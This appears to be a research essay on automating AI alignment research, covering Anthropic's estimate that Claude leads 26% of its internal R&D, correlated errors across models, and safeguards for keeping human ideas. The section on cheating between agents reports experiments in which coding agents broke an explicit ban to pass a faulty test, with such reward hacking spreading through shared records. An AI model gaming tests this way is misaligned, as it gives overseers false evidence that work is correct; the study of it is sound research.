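Both projects gave the agents well-defined tasks. For everyday research, the best available figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its own AI research and development in August 2026.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full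 autonomy, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

The estimate had been under 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, and none was fully autonomous, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

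Claude models did both the investigating and the rating, so they may share misconceptions about how much Claude contributes. Written records could also distort the result, because they include a complete log of an agent's work but omit conversations in a corridor. The result also depends on how one weights the categories, since an hour spent choosing a research question may matter more than a week of routine coding.

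Even if Claude did lead 26% of the work, that would not show that people were doing less, just as a talkative AI facilitator can halve people's share of a conversation without their saying any less. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the total amount of work had also doubled, the 74% that Claude did not lead would be about one and a half times all the work done the previous year. This is only an illustration, because speed and amount of work are different, but it shows how human output can grow while the human share falls.

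Outsiders can't easily check which of these happened. The finding on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

The 26% also covers all AI research and development, of which alignment is a small part. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, according to KSL. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic considers both figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Safety research often needs less computing power than training large models, so neither figure measures how much effort people or agents put into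 it.

The distinction between leading and supervising may be unclear. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the option that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Work that counts as a collaboration may therefore contain many decisions that the AI effectively made.

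## The case for and against keeping human ideas in alignment research

AI agents can already propose and test alignment methods, so people could leave the ideas to them and only choose the problems and check the results. Researchers disagree about whether people should do this. Their arguments rest partly on predictions about AI systems that don't exist yet, but experiments can test several of the premises.

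### The case for handing research over

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives a detailed case for automation. Its core is:

1. Making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe may take a huge amount of difficult work.
2. Once AI speeds up the development of AI, there may be little time to do that work.
3. Human researchers are slow and scarce.
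4. So AI will have to do much of the work.

The second premise depends partly on choice, because developers could slow down. Carlsmith considers such restraint extremely important but doubts that a long pause is achievable. Automation also might not let safety work keep pace. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that objective measures such as revenue can show whether AI has become more capable, while judgments of alignment depend on fallible people. If capability research is easier to automate than safety research, automating both could widen the gap between them. This is a reason to expect less from automated safety work, but leaving safety work to people alone would widen the gap further.

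Carlsmith distinguishes AI that does research as well as the best human experts from "hand-off", in which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe and sound. A shortage of researchers is a reason to add AI labour, but not to drop human ideas unless producing them delays the agents or takes time that people could spend better.

Wen and colleagues, at Anthropic, argue that people should delegate well-specified problems to AI agents because working on them takes time from the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgment. This assumes that people will spend the time they save on those ideas. But Wen and colleagues also expect the main bottleneck to become designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting quirks in the data. Researchers who design these evaluations will be turning vague problems into scored ones, which is useful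 but makes no progress on problems that nobody can score.

Anthropic proposes another division of labour, in which Claude identifies promising methods and people refine them. In the AI writing chain, people who revised stories had far more influence than people who only reviewed them. By analogy, this plan would preserve much more of a human contribution if people change the methods than if they only approve them.

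### Shared blind spots

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, make the most serious argument for keeping human ideas in alignment research. Agents built on the same model share its training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Judging whether a new AI is safe means combining many pieces of research, and anyone who assumes that the mistakes in them are independent will be overconfident in the conclusion. A large body of automated research could therefore make a dangerous model look safe, even if no agent tried to deceive anyone.

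Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they miss it independently, the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that hides the flaw. Then the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, however many papers there are.

There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that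 models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judged which of two AI answers was better. They estimated how many independent judges n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two.

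Errors in the answer key could exaggerate this figure. Suppose 5% of the key's answers were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 3% of the pairs. Each judge would appear to be right about 92% of the time, close to the rate for these three, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59 even though the judges had no weaknesses in common. Hossain and colleagues found that altering the answer key hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that errors in the key would affect their correlation much less.

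Making the same errors on questions is also different from missing the same research ideas. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas more directly by giving 12 models from four providers the full text of scientific papers and asking for new hypotheses that would extend the work. It used a measure that converts similarity into an effective number of distinct ideas. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. In biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

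These figures have no human baseline. Ten scientists extending the same paper would also propose related hypotheses, and in the survey by Bao and colleagues, hypotheses from reasoning models were about as varied as the authors' own. The experiment by Bisht and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence that switching models adds little variety, and weaker evidence that people would add much more.

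### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, covering 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the ban to pass the faulty test, for instance by writing code to return the wrong answer.

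| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Team record with only honest work | 4% |
| Team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Network of 256, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network of 256, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Most of these results show the effect of contact between agents. The same model rarely cheated when it worked alone, so keeping the agents apart would have prevented most of the cheating. But isolation would not prevent a mistake that every copy of a model makes on its own.

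One result is closer to the argument about shared training. Thirty of 68 agents working alone, with no view of others' work, cheated when their prompt said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only four of 68 cheated when they worked in teams with an empty record and a prompt that lacked that sentence. A single sentence in a shared prompt can shift the behavior of many separate copies of a model in the same direction.

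Neither result demonstrates a shared blind spot, a fault that agents fail to notice, because an agent that cheated may well have noticed that the test was wrong. The task also made copying unusually attractive, since no honest solution could pass and a teammate's cheat was the only working example. Most research allows some honest way to make progress.

The experiments don't show whether mistaken ideas spread as easily as cheating. In the first experiment, cheating agents wrote their own code even when they had seen a cheat, which resembles how an idea spreads. But agents might adopt a false hypothesis more readily than a forbidden shortcut because it can look legitimate, or they might test it and drop it. An experimenter could put a flawed finding in the forum that research agents share, then count how many agents build on it and how many check it first.

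The results may not apply to every model, since about 80% of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Opus 5.5's record is not a reason to trust one company's models in general. In Anthropic's own experiment on ten alignment failures, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

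### Assigning variety and mixing models

One response to the worry that agents are too similar is that people can assign them different directions. In the April experiment at Anthropic, agents with separate directions explored more widely and scored higher. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends also giving systems independent data, assumptions and search procedures, but does not test this. A list of directions can only include approaches that someone has thought of, so although it widens the search, it can't remove a misconception that the agents share with whoever wrote it.

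Research teams can also mix different developers' models, though the benefit varies. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) finds that the error patterns of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of a group of other models correlated at 0.90. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) finds less independence in forecasts of new events, with errors correlating at 0.75 among Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models.

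Adding weaker models may help more than adding another leading one. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading judges, the small models made different mistakes, so the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made more mistakes, and a majority vote of the 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

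A varied group of models often includes one with the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that for each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, although about 5% of the problems in a mathematics test were too hard for every model tried. But somebody has to recognise the right answer when only a minority of models give it, because a majority vote can miss it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

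### The skill to judge

People may become worse at judging alignment research if they stop producing ideas themselves. This argument assumes that researchers learn to judge work largely by doing similar work, and that the skill fades without practice. If so, handing research over to AI would gradually weaken the human checks that make doing so safe.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) add that people may not notice the loss. They describe an illusion of explanatory depth, in which scientists who rely on AI think they understand a subject better than they do. Someone using AI outside their own field may also not recognize when a result is too good to be true. Messeri and Crockett see less risk in delegating work that scientists could do themselves, such as code they could have written with enough time.

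The evidence for a lasting loss of judgment is indirect. In experiments, people solved fewer problems alone minutes after losing access to AI, but these experiments did not run for years, and they tested people's ability to do the work, not to judge it. Editors and funders also judge much research they could not have produced. Bowkis and colleagues expect people's later role to resemble that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

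That role may be harder with AI. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

AI could help people evaluate research by breaking it into smaller claims or by arguing both sides. Carlsmith is hopeful about such methods but doubts that they could let even a large team of untrained online workers evaluate new string theory research. This is a reason for people to maintain their expertise, but expertise has limits too. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, where no experiment or proof is available to settle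 disputes. Alignment research includes such questions, and continuing to write proposals will not by itself make people good at answering them.

Using a similar model as the judge creates another problem. *Great Models Think Alike* finds that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because the judges marked shared wrong answers as correct. A model that checks its successor might likewise overlook faults they share.

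But an agent doesn't have to recognise a fault by reflection if an outside test can reveal it. At Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 used such tests to reduce known alignment failures in an early version of a stronger Claude model. The worry is therefore greatest for faults that no test covers. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

### Drift towards problems with a score

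Agents might make researchers more likely to neglect these untested faults. Messeri and Crockett compare science with farming, where growing a single crop is efficient but leaves the harvest more vulnerable to disease. They expect scientists to study more questions that suit AI and fewer that don't, and to mistake the hypotheses AI can test for all the testable ones. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires, which are easy to put online, became more common than measurements of behaviour.

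Applied to alignment, the argument is:

1. Agents make the fastest progress on problems with a clear score.
2. Researchers and funders move towards work that shows fast progress.
3. Some of the most important alignment problems have no good score.
4. So those problems will get too little attention.

Carlsmith would dispute how widely the first premise applies. Much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, in which people judge an experiment by whether its explanation fits the data and predicts new results. If agents can do such work well, they could also run many experiments on how to evaluate conceptual research. That is plausible, but both of Anthropic's projects used numerical scores, so they provide little evidence for it. The second premise is a prediction about people and institutions, which researchers could test with better records of how laboratories divide their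 staff and computing.

### How varied human research is

Keeping people involved helps less if they all think alike. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on safety, 94% relied on automated metrics, so research agents can't be the main reason for the preference for such metrics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics, and eight safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro define safety mainly in terms of highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, which explains part of the difference. The figures still suggest that many human researchers can leave out the same things.

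Alignment research is more varied than the work labeled safety. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes three aims that researchers pursue under the name, including preventing AI from seizing power and making it socially judicious. But researchers with different aims seldom work together. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) finds that more than 80% of collaborations on 6,442 papers stayed within either safety or ethics. An AI agent that reads both literatures could in principle combine them more easily than researchers who rarely meet.

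Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased, but argue that science as a whole corrects mistakes through replication, criticism and damage to the reputations of people who are wrong. Alignment research may have less of this protection than other fields. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that a pilot audit found no independent verification in any of the papers it covered.

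The claim that people bring more variety than AI models needs a direct test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers some support. It found that forecasting errors correlated at about 0.77 among three AI models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the human range comes from earlier work on other questions. In Anthropic's comparison on alignment problems, a language model rated the researchers' ideas no more novel than the agents' ordinary ones, though the researchers were specialists and people from other fields might have differed more. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that teams whose members think differently solve problems better, which supports keeping a variety of people involved, not just more of the same experts.

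### Practices that the arguments support

The easiest safeguard is to have people write down their proposals before the agents start. This keeps people from anchoring on the agents' ideas, helps them stay in practice and provides a baseline for comparison. Bisht and colleagues recommend that AI agents do the same by registering each hypothesis before testing it. An automated system could do this with little extra work.

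A laboratory could also set aside a fixed share of staff time and computing for problems without a score. It would have to decide the share in advance, because scored projects will usually seem to be making more progress.

| Practice | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record human proposals before agents start | Anchoring, loss of skill | Untested in alignment research |
| Reserve effort for problems without a score | Drift towards scored problems | Untested |
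| Give agents different directions | Convergence on a few methods | One team with directions, one without |
| Mix developers and include weaker models | Shared errors | Tested on judging answers, not on research |
| Accept work only after hidden tests | Spread of cheating | Untested proposal by Vaid |
| Warn agents before flawed work is accepted | Spread of cheating | Tested: 20% cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came with an accepted cheat |
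| Plant errors for reviewers to find | Loss of skill | Untested |
| Measure the variety of all proposals together | Unnoticed narrowing | Detects narrowing, not shown to reduce it |

The last practice matters because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a thousand ideas can each be new to the literature and still be variations on a few templates.

A laboratory could test whether human proposals improve alignment research by including them in a randomly chosen half of its new projects. It would count the distinct approaches tried in each project and have outside researchers look for flaws the team had missed. If the projects with human proposals did no better over many projects, the case for keeping human ideas would depend mainly on preserving people's ability to judge research ideas.
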